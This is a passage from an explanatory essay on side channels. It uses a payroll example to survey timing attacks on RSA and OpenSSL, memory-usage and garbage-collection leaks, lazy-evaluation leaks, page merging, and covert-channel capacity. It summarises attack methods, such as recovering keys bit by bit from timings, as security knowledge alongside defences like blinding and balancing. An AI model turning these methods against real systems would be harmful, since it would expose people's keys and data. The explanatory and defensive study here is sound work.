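    if the bit is 1 then r := s * y mod n else r := s
    s := r * r mod n
return r
```

The total time reveals more than how many bits of x are 1, because the time for each multiplication also depends slightly on the numbers involved. An observer who knows the first few bits of x can calculate s at that point for any y, and so predict how long the next multiplication would take. If the next bit is 1, runs with a slow predicted multiplication will tend to be slow overall. If it is 0, the program skips the multiplication, so the prediction is unrelated to the measured time.

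To decide between the two possible values of a bit, Kocher subtracted the predicted time from each measurement and looked at how much the remaining times varied. A correct guess removes a source of variation, while a wrong guess adds one. The observer then moves on to the next bit using the same measurements. After a wrong guess, later predictions no longer match the measurements, so the observer can notice the mistake and go back.

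Kocher tested this on a 120 MHz Pentium, taking accurate timings on the machine itself. The secret power was 256 bits long, and the software processed it two bits at a time. A full calculation took about 420,000 microseconds, while the time for a single multiplication typically varied by only about 12 microseconds. With 250 timings per group, the method picked the correct step in 88.5% of 2,450 comparisons, slightly better than the 84% he had predicted from his formula. Kocher described his attacks on faster forms of RSA as theoretical.

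Many people still thought web servers were safe, because the other programs running on a server would hide such small differences. Brumley and Boneh (2003), in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, tested this on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Their client sent numbers for an OpenSSL server to decrypt and timed the replies. The private key depended on two secret primes, and decryption took a slightly different time for numbers just below one of the primes than for numbers just above it. This let Brumley and Boneh find the smaller prime by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Once they had the first half of its bits, a known algebraic method gave the rest.

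For each bit, the researchers compared two groups of 400 neighbouring numbers and timed each number seven times. This took about 1.4 million queries and two hours for a 1,024-bit key. The attack also worked between buildings half a mile apart, with three routers in between. The timing difference was only about 0.05% of the decryption time, and it was sensitive to details that seem irrelevant to security. In one test, the researchers added six instructions that did nothing except shift the rest of the program in memory, and for one of the two bits they examined, the slower case became the faster one. A test that finds no leak in one version of a program is therefore weak evidence that the next version has none.

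Both papers recommend a defence called blinding, which multiplies the input by a fresh random number before the calculation and removes its effect afterwards. The observer no longer knows which number the program is working on, so can't predict how long any step will take. Blinding defeated Brumley and Boneh's attack with a reported 2% to 10% loss of speed, and OpenSSL turned it on by default. Kocher points out that blinding can't be proved to work for every program, since a maliciously designed one could have running times with sharp spikes that correspond to bits of the key. Blinding also requires a calculation that allows the random number's effect to be removed at the end, and most payroll code doesn't allow this.

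### Why random delay only slows the observer

Adding a random delay to every run seems like a simpler defence. Suppose a salary above 100,000 adds 1 millisecond to the payroll function, and the company adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. One timing then tells the contractor almost nothing. But if the contractor can time the same salary repeatedly, the random delays partly cancel out in the average. The average of n independent timings has a standard deviation of

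100 / √n milliseconds.

After 10,000 timings this error is 1 millisecond, as large as the difference the contractor is looking for. After a million timings it is 0.1 milliseconds, and the difference is easy to see. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of timings, the contractor needs 100 times as many timings if the delay is ten times as variable. Kocher gives a similar calculation for a system that an attacker can break with 1,000 timings when its running time has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the number to about 10 million, but the delay would have to average several seconds per run. Ten million timings is more than most attackers can collect, but Kocher didn't consider it an adequate margin for encryption.

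Random delay works better when the observer can't repeat the measurement. If the function runs once a month for each employee, the contractor gets 12 timings a year, and averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of only about 3.5. But the delay helps only with honest code, because a hostile contractor can use a longer pause.

The square-root rule assumes that each timing is independent of the others, which often isn't true. One run changes what is in the cache and so affects the next. An earlier testing tool had reported a leak in the encryption library mbedTLS that its developers couldn't confirm by reading the code. Dunsche and colleagues found strong correlation between successive measurements in this case, which had probably caused a false positive.

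### How much protection a network gives

Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, measured the smallest timing difference an observer can detect over a network. A 2007 manuscript of the paper describes tens of millions of trials in which a client asked a server to reply after a set time, between 100 nanoseconds and 8 milliseconds. The clients were on the same local network or on research machines around the world. A simulated attacker had to decide, with error rates below 5%, whether two sets of replies came from the same waiting time. With 1,000 measurements, the attacker could detect differences of 200 nanoseconds on the local network and about 30 microseconds over the internet.

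Averaging was a poor way to remove network noise, because most replies arrive at about the same time and the few that arrive very late distort the average. Crosby and colleagues did much better by sorting the replies and using only some of the fastest, often from the first 6%. They found no significant link between the amount of noise and the number of network hops, so a distant observer isn't necessarily worse off than a nearby one. A busy web server added only about a microsecond of noise at 1,000 measurements. The results somewhat favour the attacker, because the simulation used the known waiting times to pick the best settings for each test.

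Crosby and colleagues advised developers to limit differences in running time to a few microseconds at most. That was reasonable for an observer who times one request after another, but *Timeless Timing Attacks* (Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to avoid most of the network noise. The observer puts two requests into a single network packet, so that any delay on the way to the server affects both equally. The server works on both at once and replies first to whichever finishes first. The observer needs only the order of the replies, which the protocol's sequence numbers preserve even if the replies are delayed on the way back. One task serves as the clock for the other, as with the two threads that share `band`.

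The table gives the average number of measurements that Van Goethem and colleagues needed for 95% accuracy. They stopped at 100,000.

| Difference in processing time | Pairs of requests, using the order of replies | Single requests, timed within Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nanoseconds | 39,342 | Not detected |
| 1 microsecond | 466 | Not detected |
| 10 microseconds | 11 | 23,220 |
| 20 microseconds | 6 | 2,926 |
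| 50 microseconds | 6 | 333 |

The server in these tests did nothing but wait, and the running time of real programs varies more from run to run. The method also needs a protocol that can carry two requests in one packet and a server that handles them in parallel. But Van Goethem and colleagues found a practical case on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws to companies. A search of a company's private reports took longer when it found something. An attacker who could get someone with access to visit a malicious web page needed fewer than 20 pairs of requests to tell whether a search term appeared in the reports. HackerOne had received seven other reports of a timing leak in the same search, but theirs was the first to show an attack was feasible. The site has since fixed the leak.

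Researchers still disagree about how small a timing difference has to be before it is safe to ignore. Dunsche and colleagues note that some have treated anything below 100 nanoseconds as unexploitable, while Hubert Kario argues that an observer on a local network can detect a single clock cycle. Dunsche and colleagues' own test lets the developer choose the threshold. When they measured KyberSlash again, they found no significant leak at a threshold of 100 nanoseconds but did find one under Kario's stricter assumption, so whether the same measurements pass can depend on what the developer assumes about the observer.

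### Banning secret loops and balancing branches

A compiler can try to remove the differences before the program runs, so that an observer has nothing to measure. *Eliminating Covert Flows with Minimum Typings* (Volpano and Smith, 1997) describes an early checker that rejects every loop whose condition depends on a secret, including the honest contractor's, and every loop inside a branch that depends on a secret. Volpano and Smith applied the same rule to division, because dividing by zero stops the program. They proved that if two runs of an accepted program agree on public data, both finish, both hang or both stop with an error.

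These rules don't prevent timing leaks, because they still allow ordinary branches on the salary, such as the one that adds a surcharge. A secret branch can't contain a loop, so it adds only a limited amount of time, but a public loop can repeat the branch a million times.

Volpano and Smith also considered a stricter version in which branch conditions must be public too. They proved that this rules out timing differences between runs, but thought it might be "too restrictive to be practical". The contractor could no longer write `if salary > 100000`, and would have to do the arithmetic for every bracket and multiply the parts that don't apply by zero. Rules for constant-time code later took a similar approach. The proof is for a small language with no arrays, so it doesn't cover table lookups that depend on a secret. It also can't guarantee that a real processor multiplies every pair of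 numbers at the same speed.

Agat (2000) kept the branches and made them equally long. Barthe, Rezk and Warnier describe the method as padding the program with dummy assignments and dummy branches that take exactly as long as real ones but have no effect on the result. In the payroll function, a salary below 100,000 would get a dummy addition in place of the surcharge:

```
if salary > 100000 then tax := tax + surcharge
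                   else dummy := tax + surcharge
```

A simple way to make longer branches take the same time is to add a dummy copy of each branch to the other. Every run then takes as long as both branches together, and running time grows quickly when branches contain further branches. Agat's method still rejects loops with secret conditions, because the compiler can't add the right amount of padding when the number of passes is unknown. It also rejects public assignments inside secret branches, as Denning and Denning's check does.

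The main weakness of adding dummy instructions is the assumption that they take as long as real ones. Brumley and Boneh warn that a compiler may delete a dummy step because nothing uses its result. Kocher notes that always doing the optional multiplication in his example wouldn't make the program run in constant time, because the squaring and all later steps would still work on different numbers. The two sides of a branch also occupy different places in memory, so one may be in the cache when the other isn't.

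Mantel and Starostin (2015), in *Transforming Out Timing Leaks, More or Less*, compared four ways of removing timing leaks from branches, including Agat's, and estimated how much information could still leak after each one. The methods differed in how much security they added and how much they slowed the program down. This was true even of methods that researchers had proved to establish timing-sensitive noninterference, since those proofs use an idealised model of time.

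Unlike advice to programmers, balancing lets the company protect the contractor's code without the contractor's help. The compiler would either make the deliberate pause on odd salaries part of every run or, if the pause used a loop that depended on secret data, reject the function. A hostile contractor could still exploit timing differences that the compiler's model of time ignores, such as those caused by the cache.

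## Can memory use and the language runtime reveal a secret?

The payroll function shares more than the processor's cache with other code. It stores its data in a heap, the region of memory a program draws on as it runs, which other parts of the same program usually use too. The language's runtime, the support software that runs alongside a program, reclaims memory the program no longer needs and may keep results for later use. The machine may belong to a cloud provider that runs many customers' code on it. All of this can carry information about the salary to somebody else, even though none of it appears in the function's type.

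Decades ago, memory use could reveal passwords on TENEX, an operating system for the PDP-10 computer. Users could make the system's password check reach unloaded memory partway through a guessed password. This caused an interruption only if the check got that far, which showed whether the earlier letters were right. Users could therefore guess a password letter by letter, as in a timing attack, but without needing a clock.

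### Recognising web pages from a browser's memory use

Operating systems commonly let any user see how much memory each program is using, for example to find out which one is slowing the machine down. Jana and Shmatikov's *Memento* (2012) showed that these figures can reveal which web page another user is viewing. The observer was an ordinary program without special permissions, such as a game on an Android phone. It could see only the total size of the browser's memory, which Linux reports in units of 4 kilobytes, and not the memory's contents or the browser's network traffic.

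As a browser loads a page, it takes memory for images, scripts and other content, and the total passes through a series of values. Jana and Shmatikov recorded each value and how often it occurred, and called the record a memprint. They measured the similarity of two memprints by dividing what they had in common by everything that appeared in either:

J(m₁, m₂) = |m₁ ∩ m₂| / |m₁ ∪ m₂|

Identical memprints score 1, and memprints with no values in common score 0. The observer collects memprints of many pages in advance, possibly on a different computer, then looks for one that is similar enough to the memory use of the victim's browser. When Jana and Shmatikov loaded saved copies of 20 pages on ten machines with different processors and amounts of memory, each page gave the same memprint on all ten.

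The researchers tested the front pages of popular websites. A page counted as distinguishable if its memprints resembled each other more than they resembled those of any other site, with an allowance for variation between visits. Depending on the browser, 30% to 50% of pages were distinguishable. In Chrome, 48% of a random 1,000 pages were distinguishable when compared with 20,000 sites, and 43% when compared with 100,000.

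They then set the required similarity so high that no page from another site in the test could match. The observer still recognised a quarter of the distinguishable pages on every visit, and up to three quarters on at least one visit in five. For Chrome, this means that the observer recognised about one front page in eight every time.

Memory use revealed more than the name of the site. On a medical website, it grew by different amounts for pages about different illnesses. On a dating site, it jumped when the user logged in. The dating site showed Flash advertisements only to free members, and these ran in a separate process, so the observer could also tell whether the user was a paying member.

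Other activity on the machine gave little protection. When Jana and Shmatikov ran a second program that took up 36% of the processor, recognition improved, because the extra load slowed the browser more than it slowed the observer.

The observer could still mistake a page outside the test set for one inside it. Pages with changing advertisements or a common template were hard to recognise. Firefox ran all sites in one process, so accuracy fell after the first page. The observer also needed new memprints for each major version of a browser. The tests used Chrome 13 and Firefox 3.6, so the percentages are weak evidence about current browsers. But any program has the same problem if its memory use depends on a secret and other users can watch that memory use change.

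A payroll function that isn't designed to leak salaries probably wouldn't reveal them through its memory use. Programs usually get memory from the operating system in large chunks and divide it up themselves, so a few extra kilobytes for a high salary may not change the reported total. But a function designed to leak them could take a gigabyte whenever the salary is an odd number, which would show in the total.

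One defence is to stop users from seeing the memory use of other people's programs. Jana and Shmatikov expected this to cause few problems on Android, where 24 of the 30 standard applications never opened the files concerned and the other six used them only to look up their own start-up settings. Figures for the whole machine, such as total free memory, would still give a rougher picture of a program's memory use. A program can also hide its activity by managing its memory internally, as Java programs do. The attack failed against a browser written in Java.

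### Running out of memory

Code that cannot read memory statistics can still detect whether memory is available by trying to allocate some. Suppose the payroll function and a reporting routine share a heap of 1,000 megabytes. The function uses 600 megabytes if the salary is above 100,000 and almost none otherwise. If the routine tries to allocate 500 megabytes while the function is still running, the allocation fails only if the salary is above 100,000, so the result reveals one bit about the salary. If the failure crashes the program, everyone who uses the program can learn that bit too.

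Programmers also want to prevent such crashes simply to keep their servers running. Riedel (2012), in *"containing" memory-consuming computations*, asked the developers of GHC, the main compiler for the language Haskell, for a way to stop a single computation from using so much memory that it crashed a long-running server. Haskell already had a function for stopping computations that took too long.

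Yang and Mazières (2014), in *Dynamic space limits for Haskell*, addressed the problem by limiting the memory of individual computations. In the version Yang (2013) announced to Haskell users, a program could start a thread with a limit in bytes, and the runtime would kill the thread if it held more than that on the heap.

In the payroll example, the company could limit the function to 400 megabytes and reserve the other 600 for the reporting routine. The routine's request would then succeed for every salary. The limits must not add up to more than the available memory, or two computations could exhaust the heap while each stays within its limit. The caller can also still see that the runtime killed the function, so the system has to seal that failure like any other result and continue as if nothing had happened.

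A hostile function could also overshoot its limit. It would get at most one more turn on the processor before the runtime reacted, but it could use a lot of memory in that time (Yang, 2013, *Resource limits for Haskell*). Branwen (2013), in *Resource Limits for Haskell*, noted that a draft of the paper seemed to test the limits only on ordinary code, not on code written to defeat them. GHC's developers never adopted the feature. Yang (2016), in *localized memory management?*, explained that it slightly slowed programs that did not use limits and did not seem to justify a separate version of the compiler's output.

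### Pauses for garbage collection

Java hides a program's memory use from outsiders by managing memory itself, but this creates a different leak inside the program. Java, JavaScript and Haskell all have a garbage collector, which frees memory holding data the program can no longer reach. Collection can pause the program for many milliseconds. Degenbaev and Ernst (2016) point out in *Idle Time Garbage Collection Scheduling* that users may notice these pauses in animations, which typically have less than 17 milliseconds to draw each frame.

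The length of a garbage collection pause depends on what is in memory. One common type of collector copies the data still in use to a fresh area and then clears the old one, so it takes longer when more data is in use. Another type marks the data in use and then sweeps through the whole heap. With either type, code that handles secrets can affect how long other code has to wait.

Pedersen and Askarov, in *From trash to treasure* (2017), turned this into a working channel. They considered programs with two parts. The secret part can read the salary but cannot send anything, and the public part can send messages but cannot read the salary. One of their examples looks like this in the payroll setting:

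```
if salary > 100000 then make a large array and discard it
start := clock
make another array
wait := clock - start
```

Suppose each array takes 60 megabytes and the collector runs when the heap would exceed 100 megabytes. If the salary is above 100,000, the discarded array still takes up space, so creating the second one triggers a collection and `wait` is long. For a lower salary, the second array fits without a collection, so `wait` is short. The clock starts after the secret part has finished, so making that part take the same time for every salary would not prevent the leak.

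A second version leaves more data in use for a 1 than for a 0, so the collector has more to copy. Pedersen and Askarov ran it on two of Java's collectors, and a similar program on V8, Google's JavaScript engine. The pauses for 1s and 0s clearly differed on all three. By repeating the measurement 10 to 20 times for each bit, they could read a 32-bit number at 0.98 bytes per second on a laptop.

At that rate, leaking a 20-bit salary takes about 2.6 seconds, much longer than counting up to the salary and then hanging. But the collector leaks every bit at the same speed, so a 128-bit key would take only about 16 seconds, whereas counting up to it would take too long to be practical.

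The channel works even if the public part has no clock. Pedersen and Askarov also had a server send a message, make an array and send a second message. A client on the same internal network, where a message and its reply took half a millisecond, could see the difference in the time between the two messages. They did not test the channel over the internet.

### A collector that keeps secrets apart

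Pedersen and Askarov showed that it is not enough to stop the collector from clearing secret data while public code waits, because information also leaks the other way. If the collector clears public data while secret code runs, later public code gets its memory sooner because that work is already done. Their design therefore divides the heap by level of secrecy and lets the collector touch only the part that matches the level of the running code.

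Several other rules support this one:

- Data in the secret part may not point to data in the public part. Otherwise a secret could decide whether a piece of public memory was still in use.
- Secret code runs in blocks of fixed length. The programmer sets the time for each block, and the program waits until that time is up before it continues. If a block takes too long, the program stops there for good.
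- Code may not branch on a clock reading or use one to decide how much memory to take.

Pedersen and Askarov proved that programs that follow these rules satisfy timing-sensitive noninterference, provided that only runs that finish are compared. The proof is for a small model language, measures time in program steps, and assumes that the heap never fills up. They did not build the collector, so nobody knows how much it would slow programs down or how much memory it would waste by leaving garbage in one part while the other runs short.

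They accepted the remaining leaks through programs that hang or run out of memory because they reasoned that such leaks cannot be scaled up efficiently. That reasoning does not hold for small secrets or repeated runs.

Real-time garbage collectors work in short steps to avoid long pauses. Pedersen and Askarov did not test any, but they expected that these collectors would not prevent the leak, because a collector that clears secret data while public code is running still takes an amount of time that depends on the secret.

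### Who used the value first?

The garbage collector leaks because one part of a program leaves behind data that makes another part wait. In a lazy language, a function can leave something behind without taking any memory for itself. Haskell computes a value only when something needs it and then keeps the result, so the first use may be slow but later uses are quick. A pure function cannot change the value, but using it makes later uses by other code faster.

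Buiras and Russo, in *Lazy Programs Leak Secrets* (2013), used this against LIO, a Haskell library that keeps track of which threads have read secrets and stops them from sending anything public. Vassena, Breitner and Russo, in *Securing Concurrent Lazy Programs Against Information Leakage* (2017), give a version with three threads, which looks like this for a salary:

```
total := sum of the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000

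Secret thread:    if salary > 100000 then check that total > 10
Public thread A:  send total - total
Public thread B:  do other work for a while, then send 1
```

The first line does not add anything up yet. The secret thread runs first, and it uses `total` only if the salary is above 100,000. Thread A then always sends 0, but it needs the value of `total` before it can send. If the secret thread has already computed `total`, A sends its message almost at once and B sends second. If not, A has to add up ten million numbers, and B sends first. Anyone who sees the order of the messages learns whether the salary is above 100,000.

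Each thread is harmless alone, because the secret thread sends and returns nothing and the public threads never read the salary. Making the secret thread wait until a fixed time has passed would not prevent the leak, because thread A's speed depends only on whether `total` is ready. LIO could not prevent it because Haskell's runtime handles this sharing internally, and the library could not check whether a value was ready. Buiras and Russo also showed how to repeat the method for a list of secrets, although this required tuning the delays for each machine.

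The simplest repair would be to compute every shared value before the threads start, but lazy programs often contain infinite values, and computing one in full would make the program hang. Vassena and colleagues give the example of a program that adds up only the terms above one millionth in the infinite list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It finishes because it never computes the rest of the list.

Buiras and Russo proposed giving each thread its own copy of any shared value that has not yet been computed, but did not prove this secure. Vassena and colleagues developed the idea into an operation called `lazyDup`, which copies each piece of the value only when the thread reaches it, so it works even on an endless list. They applied it to MAC, a similar library in which the compiler checks which threads may read secrets before the program runs. Whenever a public thread starts a secret one, the secret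 thread works on copies. In the example, it would add up its own copy of `total` and leave the original untouched, so thread A would be equally slow for every salary.

If the secret thread had its own copy of a variable that can change, it would miss later changes and the program would behave differently. Vassena and colleagues therefore let both threads use the same variable but make the secret thread copy whatever it reads from it. The secret thread can still share a value that a public thread has already finished computing, because that passes information only from public to secret.

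Vassena and colleagues proved that programs written with this version of MAC satisfy progress-sensitive noninterference, and checked the proof in Agda, a proof assistant. The result covers a range of deterministic schedulers, where a scheduler is the part of the runtime that decides which thread runs next. It does not cover an observer with a clock. They were optimistic that `lazyDup` could be built, because a Haskell library already offered a similar operation, but they gave no measurements of the extra work the copying would cause.

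Laziness can also prevent leaks. If a computation would hang on certain salaries but nothing uses its result, a lazy program never runs it, so it can't reveal the salary by hanging. Vassena and colleagues mention an earlier extension of MAC that leaked through termination when the language computed values immediately but was secure when it computed them lazily. They concluded that it is still unclear which approach is better for security.

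### Identical pages in different virtual machines

Separate programs can share memory too, even when they belong to different customers. Cloud providers often give each customer a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares hardware with others. If several virtual machines contain the same data, the host can save memory by keeping one copy. Proxmox's *Kernel Samepage Merging (KSM)* describes how Linux does this. Linux scans memory for identical pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) and points all their users to a single copy. If one user writes to the page, Linux first makes a separate copy for that user, so the other users' data doesn't change.

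Making that copy takes time. Lindemann (2024) shows in slides that writing to a merged page takes noticeably longer than writing to a unique one. A customer can therefore learn whether a page with certain contents, such as one from a particular application, exists elsewhere on the machine. The customer must guess the whole page exactly, so this channel is better suited to detecting known software than to reading unpredictable data.

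The usual remedy is to turn merging off, which uses more memory. Proxmox, which makes software for running virtual machines, turns merging on by default. Ebner (*close #5291*, November 2025) submitted a change that would let administrators exclude individual virtual machines, because merging exposes their memory to side-channel attacks. Other machines on the same host could continue to save memory.

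Merging is one host setting that determines how well virtual machines keep secrets from each other. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) examined Firecracker, the system Amazon uses to run many customers' functions on the same hardware. Amazon's design paper listed covert channels among the risks Firecracker protects against. Weissman and colleagues found that Firecracker added no defences of its own against leaks through the processor's internal workings and relied entirely on the Linux systems inside and outside the virtual machine.

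### Where the observer has to be

All these channels depend on activity on the machine that holds the secret, but the attacker can sometimes be elsewhere.

| Channel | What has to run on the machine besides the secret code | Can someone elsewhere observe it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory statistics | A program that reads them | No |
| Running out of memory | Nothing, if the failure reaches the caller; otherwise, code that shares the memory | Yes, if the caller is elsewhere |
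| Garbage collection | Public code that shares the heap | Yes, from the gap between messages; shown on an internal network |
| Lazy evaluation | Public threads that share a value | Yes, from the order of messages |
| Merged pages | A program in another virtual machine, or a server that writes to memory when the observer sends it requests | Yes, from the server's response times |

If the payroll company runs the function on a machine with no other users or programs, nobody else can read the memory statistics, and the company can turn page merging off. Garbage collection and lazy evaluation can still leak the salary, because the code that reveals it is part of the company's own program. That code need not be malicious. If a harmless routine shares a heap with the contractor's function and sends a message after each salary, the function can delay the message by leaving more work for the garbage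 collector, and the contractor only has to see when the message arrives.

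## How are such leaks measured in bits?

A contractor who can delay a message by leaving garbage on the heap learns something about each salary, and the company needs to know how much before deciding what to do. Researchers measure leaks in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a salary that could be any of 1,048,576 (2^20) equally likely amounts contains 20 bits. Researchers count leaked bits in several ways, which can give very different results for the same program.

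### Counting outcomes

The simplest measure needs only the number of outcomes that the observer can tell apart. If there are k of them, one run reveals at most

log₂ k bits.

Suppose the company holds back each result until the next tick of a clock, and the payroll function always finishes within 16 ticks. The contractor sees only which of 16 time slots the result arrives in, so a run reveals at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits on average over all salaries, whatever the code does. It can reveal more about a particular salary. A function written to leak salaries could reserve one slot for one exact amount, and a single run would then reveal all 20 bits of the salary of anyone who earned that amount.

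Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, explains why counting outputs works for deterministic programs. Such a program sorts the possible secrets into groups, one for each output, and the observer learns only which group the secret is in. For example, a program that shows the last five bits of a 32-bit number creates 32 groups of 2²⁷ numbers each, so it reveals 5 bits and leaves 27 unknown. A program that always shows the same output has only one group, so it reveals log₂ 1 = 0 bits, which is noninterference. Smith assumes that the observer can work out which secrets belong to each group, however much computing that takes, so a real observer may learn less.

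Counting outcomes works for hostile code as well as honest code, because it doesn't depend on how the program chooses its outcomes. But the count is too high to be useful when the observer has a precise clock. If the function's running time varies by up to a second and the contractor can time it to the nanosecond, there are about a billion outcomes, or 30 bits, which is more than the salary contains. On a real machine, noise would make most of those outcomes indistinguishable.

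### Allowing for noise

Claude Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, takes noise into account. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a signal with two possible values of probability p and 1 − p is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The entropy of a variable with two possible values is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The information that gets through a channel is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the signal minus their uncertainty afterwards. The channel's capacity is the most information that can get through when the sender chooses signals optimally.

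Suppose a hostile payroll function sends one bit per run by either pausing or not pausing. It runs r times a second, and the contractor misreads a fraction p of the bits, with mistakes equally likely in both directions. The capacity is then

r(1 − H(p)) bits per second.

At 10 runs a second and 11% errors, H(p) is almost exactly 0.5, so the capacity is about 5 bits a second. The other rows of this table use the same formula:

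| Bits misread | Capacity at 10 runs a second | Time to send 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 bits per second | 13 seconds |
| 11% | 5 bits per second | 26 seconds |
| 25% | 1.9 bits per second | 68 seconds |
| 40% | 0.29 bits per second | 7 minutes |
| 49% | 0.003 bits per second | 12 hours |
| 50% | 0 | Never |

The 49% row illustrates Lampson's point about noisy channels. The contractor does barely better than a coin toss, but the function can still send an encryption key overnight by repeating and encoding the key's bits.

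*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) connected this theory to Goguen and Meseguer's model of a computer with several users. One example is a machine with a single switch that any user can flip. One user tries to send a bit to another by flipping the switch or leaving it alone, while a third user also flips it. If the receiver knows whether the third user flipped it an even or odd number of times, one bit gets through per trial. If even and odd are equally likely and the receiver doesn't know which, nothing gets through. In between, the capacity is 1 − H(q) bits per trial, where q is the probability of an even number.

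Capacity therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about the other users of the machine. Millen proved that noninterference implies zero information flow if users act independently. The reverse isn't true, since the switch violates noninterference even when the third user's flips hide the signal completely. Millen calls noninterference pessimistic because it allows for an observer who knows or controls what all the other users do. That seems the safer assumption for the payroll company, since a contractor may be able to wait until nobody else is using the machine.

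### Signals that take different amounts of time

In a timing channel, some signals take longer to send than others. For example, a function might send one signal by running for 1 second and another by running for 2 seconds, with no noise. If it uses both equally often, it sends 1 bit every 1.5 seconds, or 0.67 bits a second. It can raise this rate slightly by using the short signal more often.

One way to find the maximum is to count messages. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that last exactly t seconds. Every message ends in either a 1-second signal or a 2-second signal, so

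N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

Only 1 message lasts one second, while 2 last two seconds, 3 last three, 5 last four and 8 last five. These counts are Fibonacci numbers. In the long run, each is about x times the one before, where x² = x + 1, so x = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. Each extra second therefore adds log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits, which is the capacity.

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives this definition, which comes from Shannon, and an equivalent one for simple timing channels. Under the second, capacity is the largest possible value of H(X)/E(T), where H(X) is the average information per signal and E(T) is the average time per signal. In the example, the sender reaches capacity by using the short signal about 62% of the time. Each signal then carries 0.96 bits and takes 1.38 seconds on average, which again gives 0.69 bits a second.

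Many real channels have both noise and signals of different lengths. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) studies a channel with two signals, only one of them subject to noise, and outputs that take different times. The paper describes this channel as the basis for a large class of covert channels.

The formula also shows how a defender can lower capacity. Moskowitz and Kang point out two ways, adding noise or making signals take longer, and both can hurt honest users. In their example, a database update goes through only if every user with higher clearance agrees. One of those users can send a 1 to the person making the update by refusing it, or a 0 by agreeing. The system can add noise by making users refuse at random. If 13 other users each refuse 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits per attempt, but an honest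 update then needs nearly five attempts on average. At 20%, the capacity is 0.03 bits and an honest update needs 28 attempts.

### The Orange Book

Removing a channel can also make a system less reliable. Moskowitz and Kang describe a payroll database in which a public program asks a secret pay module to calculate an employee's wages. When the module reports that it has finished, the program resets the employee's hours to zero. The module can leak information by delaying this report. Eliminating the report would close the channel, but the program may then reset the hours before the module has read them. The database can keep old copies of the hours, but it will eventually have to delete them, and the program still has no way to confirm that its request arrived. Moskowitz and Kang concluded that designers can never remove every covert channel from a practical high-security system.

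US officials had already set limits on the speed of such channels. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, was a standard for judging the security of its computers. It classed a covert channel's rate as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal could display it. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, because every shared computer had some slow channels built deep into its design and reducing them further could be very expensive.

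These reasons concern the hardware of the time and the cost of repairs rather than the value of the secret. By this standard, the garbage collector channel that Pedersen and Askarov measured, at nearly 8 bits per second, would be too fast to accept routinely but well below the high category. The leak that Birgisson and Sabelfeld found in a certified program, at one bit per second, would be at the lower limit.

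The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) advised manufacturers and evaluators on how to meet the standard. In the top three security classes, manufacturers had to find the covert channels, determine their highest possible rates, deal with them according to a clear policy and provide evidence that they had done so. They could eliminate a channel, slow it down or record its use. The guide covers two methods for estimating rates, one based on information theory and one informal. Noise, encoding and the use of several channels together are among the factors it lists for consideration.

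The guide leaves out channels that only administrators can use, because administrators have easier ways to leak data. According to the guide, covert channels are also irrelevant on systems where users decide who may read their files, because a hostile program running for a user can copy the data into a public file. For the same reason, the payroll company should measure the function's timing leaks only after it has closed off files and messages.

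The guide and the Orange Book both call a channel's maximum rate its "bandwidth". Moskowitz and Kang objected that in communications engineering the word means the range of frequencies a signal uses. Capacity depends on that range and on the strength of the signal and the noise.

### Listing what programs share

An analyst can measure only the channels that somebody has found. Richard Kemmerer proposed a systematic search called the shared resource matrix, which Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *The Confinement Problem*, summarise. The analyst lists every resource that programs share, then every basic operation the system offers, and puts them in a table. For three of the resources in the payroll example, it might look like this:

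| Shared resource | Take memory | Discard data | Look up a table entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free heap memory | Reduces it; fails if too little is left | No immediate effect | No effect |
| Garbage waiting for collection | Takes longer if it triggers a collection | Adds to it | No effect |
| Contents of the processor's cache | May change them | No effect | Changes them; takes longer if the entry is missing |

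A channel may exist wherever secret code can change a resource and public code can detect the change. That is true of all three rows here. The analyst then has to check whether each channel works in practice and how fast it leaks information.

Crowell and colleagues say that the method gives better assurance than earlier, less systematic searches but can't guarantee that an analyst finds every channel. The result depends on which resources the analyst lists. An analyst who left out the cache would miss the leak through table lookups, and one who listed only the operations in Haskell's manual might overlook whether a shared value had already been computed.

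The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, doesn't set fixed thresholds for covert channels. A product's security requirements can limit illicit information flows, but whoever writes the requirements has to choose the maximum capacity.

### Why a slow leak can still do harm

A limit of one bit per second is reasonable protection against the theft of large files, but it does little to protect a salary. At that rate, a hostile function could reveal an employee's tax bracket in 3 seconds if there are eight brackets, an exact 20-bit salary in 20 seconds, a 128-bit encryption key in just over two minutes, and the salaries of 500 employees in under three hours.

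Even a channel with zero capacity can leak a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel that takes 1 tick of a clock to send its first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third and so on, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick,

which approaches zero as the message gets longer. Capacity describes this long-run rate, so it is zero. But the channel can send 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. If a tick is a millisecond, it can send a 20-bit salary in about 17 minutes. The program that counts up to a secret and then hangs works in much the same way, so it can leak short secrets quickly although its long-run rate is zero.

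Moskowitz and Kang's other example, a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that, also has a capacity of zero.

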